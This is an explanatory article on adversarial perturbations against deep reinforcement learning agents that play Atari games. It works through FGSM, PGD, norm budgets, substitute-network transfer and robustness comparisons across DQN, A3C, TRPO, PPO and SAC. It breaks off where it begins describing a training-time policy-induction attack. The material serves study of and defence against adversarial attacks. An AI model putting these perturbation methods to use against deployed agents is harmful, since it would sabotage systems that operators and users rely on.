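# Adversarial perturbations of game-playing reinforcement learning agents: DQN, A3C, TRPO and their successors

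## How an agent plays from pixels, and what an adversarial input is

An adversarial perturbation of a game-playing agent is a small change to the picture the agent receives, which an attacker computes to make the agent play badly. These agents are trained by deep reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a neural network, a long chain of weighted sums, plays a game over many rounds while a training algorithm adjusts the weights to earn a higher score. Computer scientists had known since 2013 that tiny perturbations can fool networks that label photographs, and in 2017 they found that networks that play video games fail in much the same way.

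The usual test bed is the Atari 2600, a home console whose games now run in a software emulator. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained networks on seven of these games using only the screen, the score, a signal that the game had ended and the list of legal actions. The networks beat all earlier methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls learning a policy directly from pixels a major achievement, but adds that a network trained for one game could not play another well.

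### From the screen to the joystick

When an agent plays Pong, the emulator stores the positions of the ball and both paddles, along with everything else it needs to continue the game. This full description is called the state. The agent never receives the state and must base each decision on the screen image, which is 210 by 160 pixels with a palette of 128 colours and comes from a video running at 60 frames a second.

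The raw frame has more detail than the network needs, so a preprocessing step keeps only the brightness of each pixel and shrinks the picture to 84 by 84 pixels. The 2013 version shrank the frame to 110 by 84 and then cut out the playing area. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, resized the frame to 84 by 84 and put brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. One frame cannot show which way the ball is travelling, so different states can produce the same picture. The preprocessing step therefore stacks the last four frames to show motion. This stack is the observation, and it contains 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers.

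The observation passes into a convolutional network. The first layer slides 16 filters, small grids of weights 8 pixels wide and 8 high, across the stack in steps of four pixels. The second layer slides 32 filters of 4 by 4 across the result. A layer of 256 units combines the second layer's outputs, and the last layer has one output for each legal action (between 4 and 18 in the seven games of 2013). Every hidden unit is a rectifier, which passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The whole network is therefore a linear function of the pixels as long as no unit's sum crosses zero.

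The agent sends its action to the emulator, which repeats it for four frames in the set-up of Huang and colleagues. The agent therefore makes fifteen decisions per second of play, and an attacker has as many chances to interfere. The emulator advances the game to its next state and returns a new picture and a reward, which is the change in the score.

The policy, π, is the rule that turns an observation into an action or into probabilities over actions. The return is the total reward the agent collects. During training, the algorithm discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step; with γ = 0.99, a point a hundred decisions away counts for about 0.37 of a point now. Attack experiments mostly report the undiscounted total, which is the score. The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible from then on.

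### Values in one agent, probabilities in the others

A deep Q-network, or DQN, produces an estimate of the Q-value at each of its outputs. Its training rests on an identity known as the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

In words, the value of an action is the expected sum of its immediate reward r and the discounted value of the best action a′ in the situation s′ that follows. The algorithm uses recorded experience to adjust the weights so that the squared difference between the two sides shrinks. Mnih and colleagues kept the latest million frames in a replay memory and drew random batches from it, because consecutive frames are too similar to make good training examples. During training, the agent takes some actions at random to explore.

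The trained DQN agent's policy is deterministic: given the same observation, it always takes the action with the highest Q-value. An attacker therefore only needs to change which action ranks highest. Suppose "up" has an estimated value of 1.32 and "stay" has 1.30. A perturbation that shifts the difference by 0.03 in favor of "stay" makes the agent stay instead of moving up. This barely affects the agent's score if the two actions really are almost equally good, but it does serious harm when the wrong action loses the point.

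*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) replaced the replay memory with many copies of the agent playing in parallel. In this method, called asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), each copy plays its own copy of the game, and all of them update one shared set of weights. The copies are usually in different parts of the game, so their experience is varied enough without a store of old frames. The network's "actor" output gives a probability for every action, using the softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to one. Its "critic" output estimates V(s), the expected return from the current situation. The advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it is than the policy's average, and training makes actions with a positive advantage more probable. An extra term in the objective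 rewards entropy, the spread of the probabilities, so that the policy does not settle on one action too early.

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) also learns action probabilities. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) addresses how large each update should be. Games played under the old policy give a good estimate of how a new policy would perform only if the two policies are similar. TRPO therefore looks for the update with the largest estimated improvement while capping the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the new action probabilities differ from the old ones. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a later variant, replaces the cap with a penalty or with a limit built into the objective (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2018).

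The trust region limits how much the policy changes when the weights are updated from one round of training to the next. An attacker exploits how much the policy changes when the picture changes, which the trust region does not limit.

A3C and TRPO agents choose actions at random, using the probabilities the network computes. A perturbation that cuts the probability of the right action from 0.9 to 0.6 makes the agent err more often, but the agent still chooses that action more than half the time.

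### Pictures that fool classifiers

Attempts to fool learning systems are older than deep networks. *Adversarial Examples*, a survey by Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), gives the example of spammers who added characters to their emails to get past filters. Deep networks turned out to be fooled by surprisingly small changes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered photographs that AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, had labelled correctly, so that it labelled every one an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 pictures was about 0.0065, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals by eye.

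They searched for the smallest perturbation r that makes the network give the picture x + r a label of the attacker's choice, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They coined the name "adversarial examples" for the results. On handwritten digits, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero, whereas random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits barely readable for a person, still left about half of them correctly labelled. The harm therefore depends much more on the direction of the perturbation than on its size.

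### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that needs only a weighted sum. Take a linear function g(x) = w·x, where x is the list of inputs and w the list of weights. Adding a perturbation η changes the output by

w·η = w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ

Let the attacker move each input by at most ε. Each term is then largest when ηᵢ equals +ε for a positive weight and −ε for a negative one. The best perturbation is therefore

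η = ε · sign(w)

and it raises the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is εmn if the n weights have an average absolute size of m.

For an Atari observation, n is 28,224. With an average absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the output shifts by 28,224 × 0.01 × 0.001, or about 0.28, although no pixel changes by more than a thousandth of the range from black to white. If this output is the lead that one action has over another, the same perturbation with its signs reversed eliminates any lead smaller than 0.28. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and with all weights at 0.01 in size the typical shift is about 0.0017, smaller by a factor of 168. Larger images help the attacker because the total shift grows with the number of pixels while the change to each stays the same.

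A neural network is not linear, but over a short distance its gradient serves as a stand-in for w. The gradient says, for every pixel, whether a slight increase would raise or lower some quantity, and for that quantity Goodfellow and colleagues took the loss J(θ, x, y), which is large when the output of a network with weights θ disagrees with the correct label y. This gives the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

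η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

One backward pass through the network yields the whole perturbation. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, a simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images and a deeper network misclassified 89.4%. On a photograph, ε = 0.007 changed the label assigned by GoogLeNet, a much larger network. An agent in a game has no correct label, so Huang and colleagues used the agent's own preferred action as the label.

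Some researchers dispute that linearity causes adversarial examples. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) argues for a rival explanation, though it describes the linear one as generally accepted at the time. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation directly by checking whether an image and its FGSM counterpart lie within one linear piece of the network, as they should if the explanation is right. They did not, and the path between them crossed more boundaries between linear pieces than a path in a random direction. This is a serious objection to the linear explanation but a much weaker one to FGSM itself, which works whenever the signs of the gradient remain accurate enough over the distance ε.

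### Measuring the budget, and spending it better

FGSM limits the change to each pixel separately by bounding the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation, which is the size of its largest entry. The ℓ2 norm is the perturbation's straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under an ℓ2 limit, an attacker can change some pixels more than others as long as the overall length stays within the limit. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and an attacker under an ℓ1 limit does best by changing only the few pixels that matter most.

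The same limit of 0.001 would allow very different amounts of change in the three norms, so Huang and colleagues rescaled it. They set the ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits to the corresponding norms of a perturbation that changes every pixel by ε. With 28,224 inputs and ε = 0.001, the ℓ2 limit is 0.168 and the ℓ1 limit is about 28.2, enough to turn 28 pixel values from black to white. The limits are then comparable, but the ℓ1 attacker still has the widest choice at the same ε, because every perturbation within the ℓ∞ limit is also within the ℓ2 limit, and every perturbation within the ℓ2 limit is also within the ℓ1 limit.

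A single step along the gradient may overshoot or point the wrong way once the network's slope has changed. Projected gradient descent, PGD, repeats FGSM in small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The projection Π moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended in different places but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD, though they conceded that isolated points with higher loss might exist. Their evidence comes from image classifiers, but it is a reason to distrust any claim of robustness that rests on FGSM alone. PGD is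 slower than FGSM because ten steps require ten gradient computations per decision, and Yuan and colleagues remark that a one-step attack may be the only feasible choice in reinforcement learning.

### What the attacker knows and what the attacker can touch

Both methods need the gradient, and computing it requires the network's weights. If the attacker has them, the attack is called white-box. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the weights and usually trains a substitute network on the same task, computes the perturbation on that network and hopes that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen transfer between classifiers of handwritten digits. Perturbations made for one network caused an error rate of 20.3% in another with smaller layers, which made no errors under larger random noise. Perturbations made for the second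 network caused an error rate of only 6.6% in the first.

The experiments share a basic threat model, which specifies what the attacker may do. In Behzadan and Munir's *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017), the attacker can change the pixel values of a video game's frames, up to a cap ε, but cannot change the score and has no direct influence on the reward function or the network's weights. The attacker intervenes between the emulator and the agent, so a perturbed frame changes where the agent sees the ball without moving the ball in the game. The agent's resulting action does affect the game, including the next frame, which the attacker can also perturb. Later work formalises this arrangement as a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). An opponent who beats an agent through legal moves falls outside this model, because those moves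 change the true state of the game and the agent observes that state accurately.

The perturbation budget limits where an attacker can alter the input. An 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. A perturbation of 0.001 is a quarter of one step, so rounding removes it if the frame is saved as an 8-bit image before it reaches the agent. An attacker with a budget this small must alter the numbers after preprocessing, just before they enter the network.

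## The 2017 Berkeley and OpenAI experiments with full access to the agent

Huang and colleagues, a team of five from Berkeley, Penn State and OpenAI, published their experiments on 8 February 2017. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, had helped introduce FGSM in 2014. Behzadan and Munir had just described an attack on an agent that was still learning, but Huang and colleagues attacked agents that were already trained, which they said nobody had done before.

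It was not obvious that the attack would work as well on agents as on image classifiers. A classifier learns from a fixed set of pictures, but an agent gathers its own examples by playing, and its training algorithm and random starting weights affect which situations it meets. Two agents that play the same game equally well might therefore rely on different features of the screen, and one training algorithm might produce more resistant agents than another. In the experiments below, the attacker has the target network's weights. Perturbations computed on a different network also lowered scores, but by less.

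### Giving FGSM a loss to raise

FGSM raises a loss that measures disagreement with a correct label, and the agent's top action a* stands in for that label. The loss is the cross-entropy between the network's action probabilities and a distribution that puts all its weight on a*, which comes down to a single term:

J = −log π(a* | x)

The loss is 0.11 when the network gives a* a probability of 0.9, and 0.51 when it gives a* a probability of 0.6. Raising the loss therefore lowers the probability of a*, the agent's most probable action. The method treats a* as the right move, which is reasonable only if the agent plays well. If the agent plays poorly, steering it away from a* can raise its score.

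A3C and TRPO networks output the probabilities that the formula needs. A DQN agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, which is equivalent to giving that action a probability of one. The loss is then zero and stays at zero when a pixel changes slightly, because the same action almost always still has the highest Q-value. The gradient is therefore zero for nearly every observation, so FGSM has no gradient signs to use.

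Huang and colleagues got round this by passing the Q-values through a softmax:

p(a) = exp(Q(x, a) / T) / Σ exp(Q(x, b) / T), with the sum over all actions b

The temperature T, which was 1 in these experiments, controls how strongly the probabilities favour the action with the highest Q-value. Only the attacker uses these probabilities, and the agent still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

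With T = 1, the gradient of the loss is

∇ₓJ = Σ p(a) · (∇ₓQ(x, a) − ∇ₓQ(x, a*)), with the sum over all actions a other than a*

Each term points in the direction that raises another action's Q-value relative to that of a*, and the softmax sets each term's weight.

### Three ways to spend the same budget

Write g for the gradient ∇ₓJ and d for the number of inputs. The attacker wants the perturbation η that raises the loss most, and over a short distance the rise is about g·η. The best choice depends on the norm that limits η:

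| Norm | Limit | Best perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | no input changes by more than ε | η = ε · sign(g) |
| ℓ2 | length of at most ε√d | η = ε√d · g / ‖g‖₂ |
| ℓ1 | total change of at most εd | push the inputs with the largest gradients to 0 or 1, one after another, until the budget runs out |

A small example shows how much the choice of norm matters. Suppose four inputs have gradients 4, 1, 1 and 0, and ε is 0.1. Under the ℓ∞ limit, the attacker moves each input by 0.1, and the loss rises by 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. The ℓ2 limit is 0.2 and the gradient's length is √18, so the loss rises by 0.85. The ℓ1 limit is 0.4, and if the first input has room to move that far, changing it alone raises the loss by 1.6. If all four gradients were equal, the three attacks would do equally well. The ℓ1 attacker therefore gains an advantage when the gradient is concentrated on a few inputs, as one would expect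 in a game like Pong, where most of the screen is empty and a few pixels show the ball.

An Atari observation has d = 28,224 pixel values, so the ℓ1 limit at ε = 0.001 is about 28.2. This is enough to turn 28 values from black to white, which is a thousandth of the observation, or seven pixels in each of its four frames. If the attacker changes the same 28 values under the ℓ2 limit of 0.168, each can move by only about 0.032, and under the ℓ∞ limit by 0.001.

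The linear estimate is least reliable for the ℓ1 attack. Moving a pixel from black to white is a large change, and the gradient at the original image may poorly predict the network's output after it.

### The agents and their scores

The experiments used Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, partly for their variety. Chopper Command and Space Invaders, for instance, involve several enemies at once. Huang and colleagues trained agents on each game with A3C, TRPO and DQN, using the same network architecture for all of them. For each pairing of game and algorithm, they trained five networks from different random starting weights and kept at most three of those that scored within 80% of the maximum over the last ten training iterations. This left at most 36 of the 60 trained agents, and only one of the five A3C agents for Seaquest qualified. Every reported score is an average over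 ten episodes.

An ℓ∞ perturbation with ε = 0.001 cut the score by half or more in many of these pairings of algorithm and game. Every algorithm and every game was vulnerable. The effect of halving a score depends on the game. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so an agent whose score falls from 20 to 10 still wins, 21 to 11 instead of 21 to 1. In Seaquest, a halved score means the agent earned half as many points.

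At equal ε, the ℓ1 attack lowered scores the most, as the calculation above would suggest. In one published example, the best ℓ1 perturbation against a DQN agent playing Pong drew a false ball below the real one. The agent had chosen a good move for the original picture, but with the false ball added it missed the real one and lost the point. A person can see this perturbation and understand why it works. In the matching ℓ∞ example, the agent also lost the point, but the attacked picture looks exactly like the original.

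Later work confirmed that changing very few pixels is enough to sharply lower an agent's score. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) describes an attacker without access to gradients who used a genetic algorithm to find the most damaging pixels and attacked only when the agent was relatively confident in its move. Changing one pixel per frame cut Breakout agents' scores by more than half for each of four training algorithms. In Qbert, changing two pixels reduced a DQN agent's score from 10,000 to zero.

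### A change smaller than one grey level

Grey levels in an 8-bit image are 1/255 apart, so a perturbation of 0.001 is about a quarter of a level. It moves a pixel from level 100 to 100.255 or 99.745, and rounding returns it to 100. Rounding also removes any other change smaller than half a level, or 0.00196. To show how small their perturbations are, Huang and colleagues point out that their attacked inputs are indistinguishable from the originals after conversion to 8 bits.

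Rounding also means that an attacker with this budget has to work inside the agent's own software. Someone who alters the console's video signal or the emulator's image file can change a pixel only by whole levels.

Frame stacking means the attacker needs even more access. When a new frame arrives, the agent already holds the previous three in memory. FGSM computes a fresh perturbation for all four at every decision, so the attacker must also rewrite the three stored frames. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021) object that this assumes too much, because an attacker who can write to the agent's memory can ruin its play by simply overwriting what is there, without adversarial perturbations. Speed is a smaller problem, at least for the faster methods. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues report that earlier attacks take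 about 1.8 milliseconds, and at 60 frames a second a new frame arrives every 16.7 milliseconds.

An attacker who can alter only the newest frame controls 7,056 of the 28,224 numbers at each decision, and has to live with each choice for the next three decisions while that frame remains in the stack. This may weaken the attack by less than the loss of three quarters of the inputs suggests. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *An Atari Model Zoo*, examined the first-layer weights of trained Atari networks and found that DQN and A2C networks give the newest frame larger weights than the older ones. (A2C, advantage actor-critic, is the version of A3C whose parallel copies update the shared weights in step.)

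Many later experiments use budgets large enough to survive rounding. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) sets ε to 1/255, or one grey level, and *Minimalistic Attacks* changes pixels only by whole levels. Other experiments use budgets too small to survive rounding. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), FGSM with ε = 0.0002, a twentieth of a grey level, reduced a DQN agent's average Pong score from 21 to −10. Changing every pixel by the same amount but with random signs left the score at 21. Results at such small budgets show how sensitive the network is, but not what an attacker could do from outside the agent's software.

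### Is DQN the most fragile?

Huang and colleagues found DQN agents more susceptible than A3C and TRPO agents, especially to ℓ∞ perturbations in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The experiments were not designed to isolate the algorithm's effect, and several other differences could have produced the same ranking. If the algorithm were the cause, the result would matter to anyone choosing how to train an agent.

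The number of agents is small. If the algorithm made no difference to how well agents withstood the attack, three DQN agents would still all rank below three A3C agents by chance one time in twenty. In Seaquest, which has a single A3C agent and at most three DQN agents, the A3C agent would rank first by chance at least one time in four. Using ten episodes per score reduces the effect of variation between episodes, but not between training runs. Chance is a less likely explanation because the results agree across three games.

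The three algorithms had different training set-ups in every game, so agreement between games does not rule out those differences as the cause of the results. TRPO and A3C agents each trained for 200 million steps on machines without graphics processors, which took a day and a half to two days. The DQN agents trained for two days on a different type of machine, and the paper specifies the length of their training in time rather than steps. The three algorithms also used separate code bases. A quirk in the DQN code, or too little training, would look the same in the results as a weakness of Q-learning.

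Differences in starting scores also make it hard to compare agents. An agent that plays well has more points to lose, and it may depend on precise timing that a weaker agent never learned. Such and colleagues met this problem when they added increasing random noise to the observations of agents from seven algorithms in 13 games. Agents that learn a policy directly lost a smaller share of their own scores than agents that learn Q-values, but the Q-value agents had started with higher scores, which confounds the comparison, as Such and colleagues note in the caption to the results. In Seaquest, all three of their A2C agents dived to the bottom of the sea and shot fish until the oxygen ran out, while the agents that had learned values played a more sophisticated game. An agent with a routine as simple as that of the A2C agents may have few decisions that an attacker could spoil.

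The softmax makes the attack depend on the scale of the Q-values, although the agent's play does not. For example, if three actions have Q-values of 1.32, 1.30 and 1.10, their probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.36, 0.35 and 0.29, so the gradient weights the second and third actions in a ratio of about 55 to 45. If all the Q-values are multiplied by 100, the probabilities become 0.88, 0.12 and almost zero, and FGSM pushes almost entirely towards the second-best action, which is the easiest to raise above the best one and usually the least harmful mistake. The size of the gradient does not matter unless the probabilities are so extreme that the computer rounds them to zero, because the ℓ∞ formula keeps only the gradient's signs and the ℓ2 formula divides by its length. The scale could therefore make DQN look either stronger or weaker than it is, and a different temperature might have changed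 its place in the ranking.

The agents also differ in how they choose actions from the network's output. Suppose there are only two actions, and a perturbation lowers the best action's probability from 0.55 to 0.45. An agent that samples its action, as the A3C and TRPO agents do, now errs 55% of the time instead of 45%, while an agent that always takes the top action goes from never erring to always erring. If the probability instead falls from 0.95 to 0.6, sampling raises the error rate from 5% to 40%, but the agent that takes the top action still never errs. Tiny perturbations mostly change close decisions, so always taking the top action could explain part of DQN's fragility at small ε. Running the A3C agents with the same rule would show how much it explains.

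### The limits of a one-step attack

An agent's performance under FGSM is an upper limit on its performance under the worst possible attack. If FGSM is further from the worst case for A3C than for DQN, the robustness ranking reflects the attack as much as the agents.

Taking more steps toward the same goal made a modest difference in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*. One of its attacks used ten steps with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next. Against an A2C agent in Road Runner, this attack reduced the score to 5,410 points, while one FGSM step reduced it to 9,198. In Freeway, both attacks left a DQN agent with 12 points out of 34. One step already causes much of the loss in score at these perturbation budgets, probably because the network is close to linear over such small changes to the input.

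The greater weakness is the attack's goal. Lowering the probability of the best action does not always minimise the score, as the same paper proves with a game of two decisions. In an example with invented numbers, the agent can take 4 points and stop, or continue to a second decision, where the right action earns 10 points and the wrong one nothing. An agent that gets the second decision right 90% of the time should continue, since that is worth 9 points on average. Suppose the attacker can lower the probability of the best action from 0.9 to 0.2 at either decision. Attacking both makes the agent stop 80% of the time, and the average score is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 points. Attacking only the second lowers the average to 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2 points. The 2017 attack would therefore steer the agent away from the decision where the attack could do the most harm.

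### Later comparisons on Atari

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* allows a closer check of the ranking because it applies the FGSM attack of Huang and colleagues to undefended DQN and A2C agents in the same five games. The perturbation budgets differ between the two algorithms, but the difference is useful because A2C always faces the larger budget.

| Game | DQN: ε | DQN: natural → attacked score | A2C: ε | A2C: natural → attacked score |
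|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 → −10 | 0.0005 | 20 → −4 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 → 819 | 0.001 | 1,615 → 1,062 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 → 30 | 0.001 | 258 → 139 |
| Road Runner | 0.0005 | 46,278 → 17,012 | 0.002 | 34,367 → 9,198 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 → 3,820 | 0.005 | 1,752 → 356 |

In Pong, Alien and Tutankham, the A2C agent lost less than the DQN agent despite facing a larger budget. The two agents had started from similar scores, so the objection about unequal starting scores does not apply to these games. A2C also did better under the strongest attack in the paper, which learns which mistakes to cause. Under that attack, DQN scored 256 and A2C 507 in Alien, while in Tutankham DQN scored 0 and A2C 71. The results for Road Runner and Seaquest are inconclusive, because the A2C agents lost a larger share of their scores but faced budgets four and ten times as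 large.

Other objections still apply. As in 2017, the DQN agents took the top action while the A2C agents sampled their actions. The DQN agents also trained for 6 million frames and the A2C agents for 10 million. Each score is an average over 1,000 episodes, so it is precise for the agent tested, but it does not show how much the score would differ with another training run.

A separate benchmark gave a similar result. *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* (2019) trained an attacker that could perturb at most five moments of an episode. The attacker lowered the score of a DQN agent by 462.5 points, an agent trained with a version of PPO by 268.2, and an A2C agent by 224. These are absolute losses, so one can again object that a better player has more points to lose.

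*Minimalistic Attacks* provides a counterexample under fairer conditions, since all four of its algorithms used the same network architecture and trained for 40 million steps. In Space Invaders, the A2C agent started with a higher score than the DQN agent but lost it faster as the attacker changed more pixels. Huang and colleagues had found DQN more susceptible to ℓ∞ attacks in this game and two others. The attack here changed a few pixels by large amounts, so the ranking may depend on the kind of perturbation as well as on the algorithm.

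Agents that learn action probabilities also differ from one another in robustness. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (2024) tested publicly available A2C and PPO agents on Atari games and found A2C generally more robust. In Qbert and Space Invaders, PPO did much worse than A2C at the largest attack budgets, although it scores higher in every Atari game without an attack. PPO descends from TRPO, so this result is a reason not to assume that A3C and TRPO are similarly resistant.

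The game can matter as much as the algorithm. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* reports that an undefended A2C agent in Bank Heist kept 972 of its 1,228 points when an attacker with the same goal of suppressing the top action could change every pixel by one grey level. An A2C agent in Pong went from winning to losing when the limit was an eighth of a grey level. Larger perturbations mostly erase the differences between games and algorithms. Tekgul and colleagues report losses of up to 100% for DQN, A2C and PPO agents at ε = 0.01, about two and a half grey levels.

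The 2017 ranking holds as a tendency. DQN agents, trained and run in the usual way, often lose more than A2C agents to tiny changes across the whole image. It remains unclear whether learning Q-values is the cause, because no comparison here varies the learning rule while keeping training, starting score and the action-selection rule fixed.

### The 2026 benchmark

A standard benchmark could supply that comparison. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, built a software library for this purpose and used it to test DQN, PPO and SAC agents. SAC (soft actor-critic) learns a policy together with value estimates and reuses stored experience. None of the agents plays from pixels. Each observation consists of 8 numbers in LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, and 25 in Highway, a driving task.

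The attacks were FGSM, a ten-step PGD and JSMA, a method that changes only the most influential inputs. Budgets ran from 0 to 0.05, with 40 episodes for each of three random seeds at every budget. Mohan and colleagues summarised each test as the area under the curve of return against budget, divided by the same area without an attack. A value of 1 means that the attack did no harm on balance. The undefended agents scored as follows:

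| Task and agent | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |
| LunarLander, SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
| Highway, DQN | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.001 |
| Highway, PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Highway, SAC | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.003 |

PPO's large apparent advantage over DQN would fit the 2017 ranking, but it may not reflect robustness. In LunarLander, the PPO agent played at close to a random level, and the attacks improved its score. Mohan and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. FGSM assumes that the agent's most probable action is a good one, but here it was often bad, so pushing the agent away from it helped. In Highway, the PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 in all 21 published combinations of attack and defence, including defences that ruined the SAC agent's performance. A policy that takes the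 same action whatever it observes would produce this result.

The comparison between DQN and SAC has a different flaw, which is that the library limits their perturbations by different norms. It uses the ℓ∞ norm for agents that choose from a list of actions, such as DQN, and the ℓ2 norm for agents with continuous actions, such as SAC setting engine thrust. At the same numerical ε, the ℓ2 limit is tighter. On 8 inputs, the longest perturbation within the ℓ∞ limit has a length of ε√8, nearly three times what a plain ℓ2 limit of ε allows. If anything, SAC's 0.590 under PGD looks worse because SAC was attacked under the tighter limit.

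PGD also harmed the DQN agent in LunarLander less than FGSM did, although PGD is meant to be the stronger attack. Its step size may explain this. Ten steps of ε/10 reach the edge of the budget only if they all point the same way, whereas FGSM reaches it in one step. Alternatively, PGD may have raised the loss more than FGSM did without lowering the score more.

Even without these flaws, results on LunarLander's 8 inputs would be weak evidence about agents that play from the screen. Pixel agents are so easy to fool because many tiny changes add up, and this effect is small with only 8 inputs. At the largest budget of 0.05, an ℓ∞ attacker in LunarLander can make changes that total 0.4, while ε = 0.001 allows a total of 28.2 in an Atari observation.

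The benchmark also covers defences that process the observation before the agent receives it. Rounding would erase the smallest perturbations in Atari while doing almost no harm, but in LunarLander it did more harm than the attack. With observations rounded to 4 bits, or 16 levels, the DQN agent's result under FGSM fell from 0.793 to 0.547. Averaging the last three observations raised SAC's result under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752. Mohan and colleagues describe such smoothing as consistently strong, but their results for Highway contradict this. The SAC agent there lost nothing to FGSM without a defence, and smoothing lowered its result from 1.002 to 0.541.

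## Attacks through a substitute network, on trained agents and during training

An attacker without the target's weights computes each perturbation on a substitute network and relies on it transferring to the target. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, trace the method to attacks on image classifiers, in which the attacker observed the target's responses and trained a replica on them and artificial examples. Copying an agent is harder because the images it receives depend on the game and on its own earlier moves.

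### How closely the two networks must agree

The linear estimate used for FGSM also shows how much an attacker loses by working on a substitute. Write g for the gradient of the target's loss and h for the gradient of the substitute's. Under an ℓ∞ limit the attacker adds ε · sign(h), and the target's loss rises by about

ε · (g₁ sign(h₁) + g₂ sign(h₂) + … + gₙ sign(hₙ))

A pixel adds ε|gᵢ| to this sum if the two gradients have the same sign there, and subtracts ε|gᵢ| if the signs differ. If the pixels with matching signs make up a share p of the total of all |gᵢ|, the loss rises 2p − 1 times as much as it would for an attacker with the target's weights. With p = 0.6 it rises a fifth as much, so the attacker needs an ε about five times as large to get the same rise. With p = 0.5 the contributions cancel.

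Under an ℓ2 limit, the corresponding fraction is the cosine of the angle between g and h. In either case, the fraction doesn't depend on the lengths of the two gradients, so a substitute can produce very different outputs from the target and still be useful. Under an ℓ1 limit, the attacker changes only the pixels where the substitute's gradient is largest. The two networks' gradients can then differ across most of the screen, provided they agree at those few pixels.

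### Transfer between trained agents

Huang and colleagues tested attacks through substitutes on the same Atari agents they had attacked with full access. In one set of tests, the attacker knows the target's architecture, training algorithm and algorithm settings, but not its random initial weights. The substitute is another agent trained on the same game with the same algorithm. In the other set, the attacker also does not know the algorithm or its settings, and the substitute is trained with a different algorithm. For example, an A3C agent may stand in for a DQN agent.

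For each game, they tried every pairing of a substitute and a target among the qualifying agents. With at most three agents per algorithm, a target had up to two substitutes from its own algorithm and up to six from the other two. Seaquest had only one qualifying A3C agent, so that agent had no substitute from its own algorithm.

Scores fell most when the attacker had the target's weights, less when the substitute was trained with the same algorithm, and least when it was trained with a different one. The paper plots these results but doesn't tabulate them, so the exact gaps are unpublished. In most games, perturbations from a substitute trained with a different algorithm still lowered scores considerably, especially at larger ε. This would be expected if the two networks' gradients only partly agree, since a larger perturbation makes up for the weaker agreement.

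The ℓ1 attack was an exception. For most pairings of game and algorithm, it was almost as effective against a network trained with a different algorithm. A likely reason is that the few pixels it changes show things that any competent player has to respond to. In Pong, for example, the attack drew a false ball, and a network that tracks the ball needs to react to something that looks like one, whichever algorithm trained it. An ℓ∞ perturbation depends on thousands of small sensitivities, which two networks are less likely to share.

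The attacker still needed the training environment. This is a small obstacle for an Atari game, because the emulator is public and a substitute took about two days to train, but a much larger one when a system's operator keeps the simulator private. The substitute also always had the same architecture as the target, because all the agents shared one, even those trained with different algorithms. The tests therefore don't show how much a wrong guess about the architecture would weaken the attack.

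### An attack on a DQN agent that is still learning

In January 2017, Behzadan and Munir published an attack they called policy induction. The attacker interferes with the agent's training and tries to make it adopt a policy the attacker has chosen. The attacker knows the reward function and the input format, but not the agent's weights or exact architecture.

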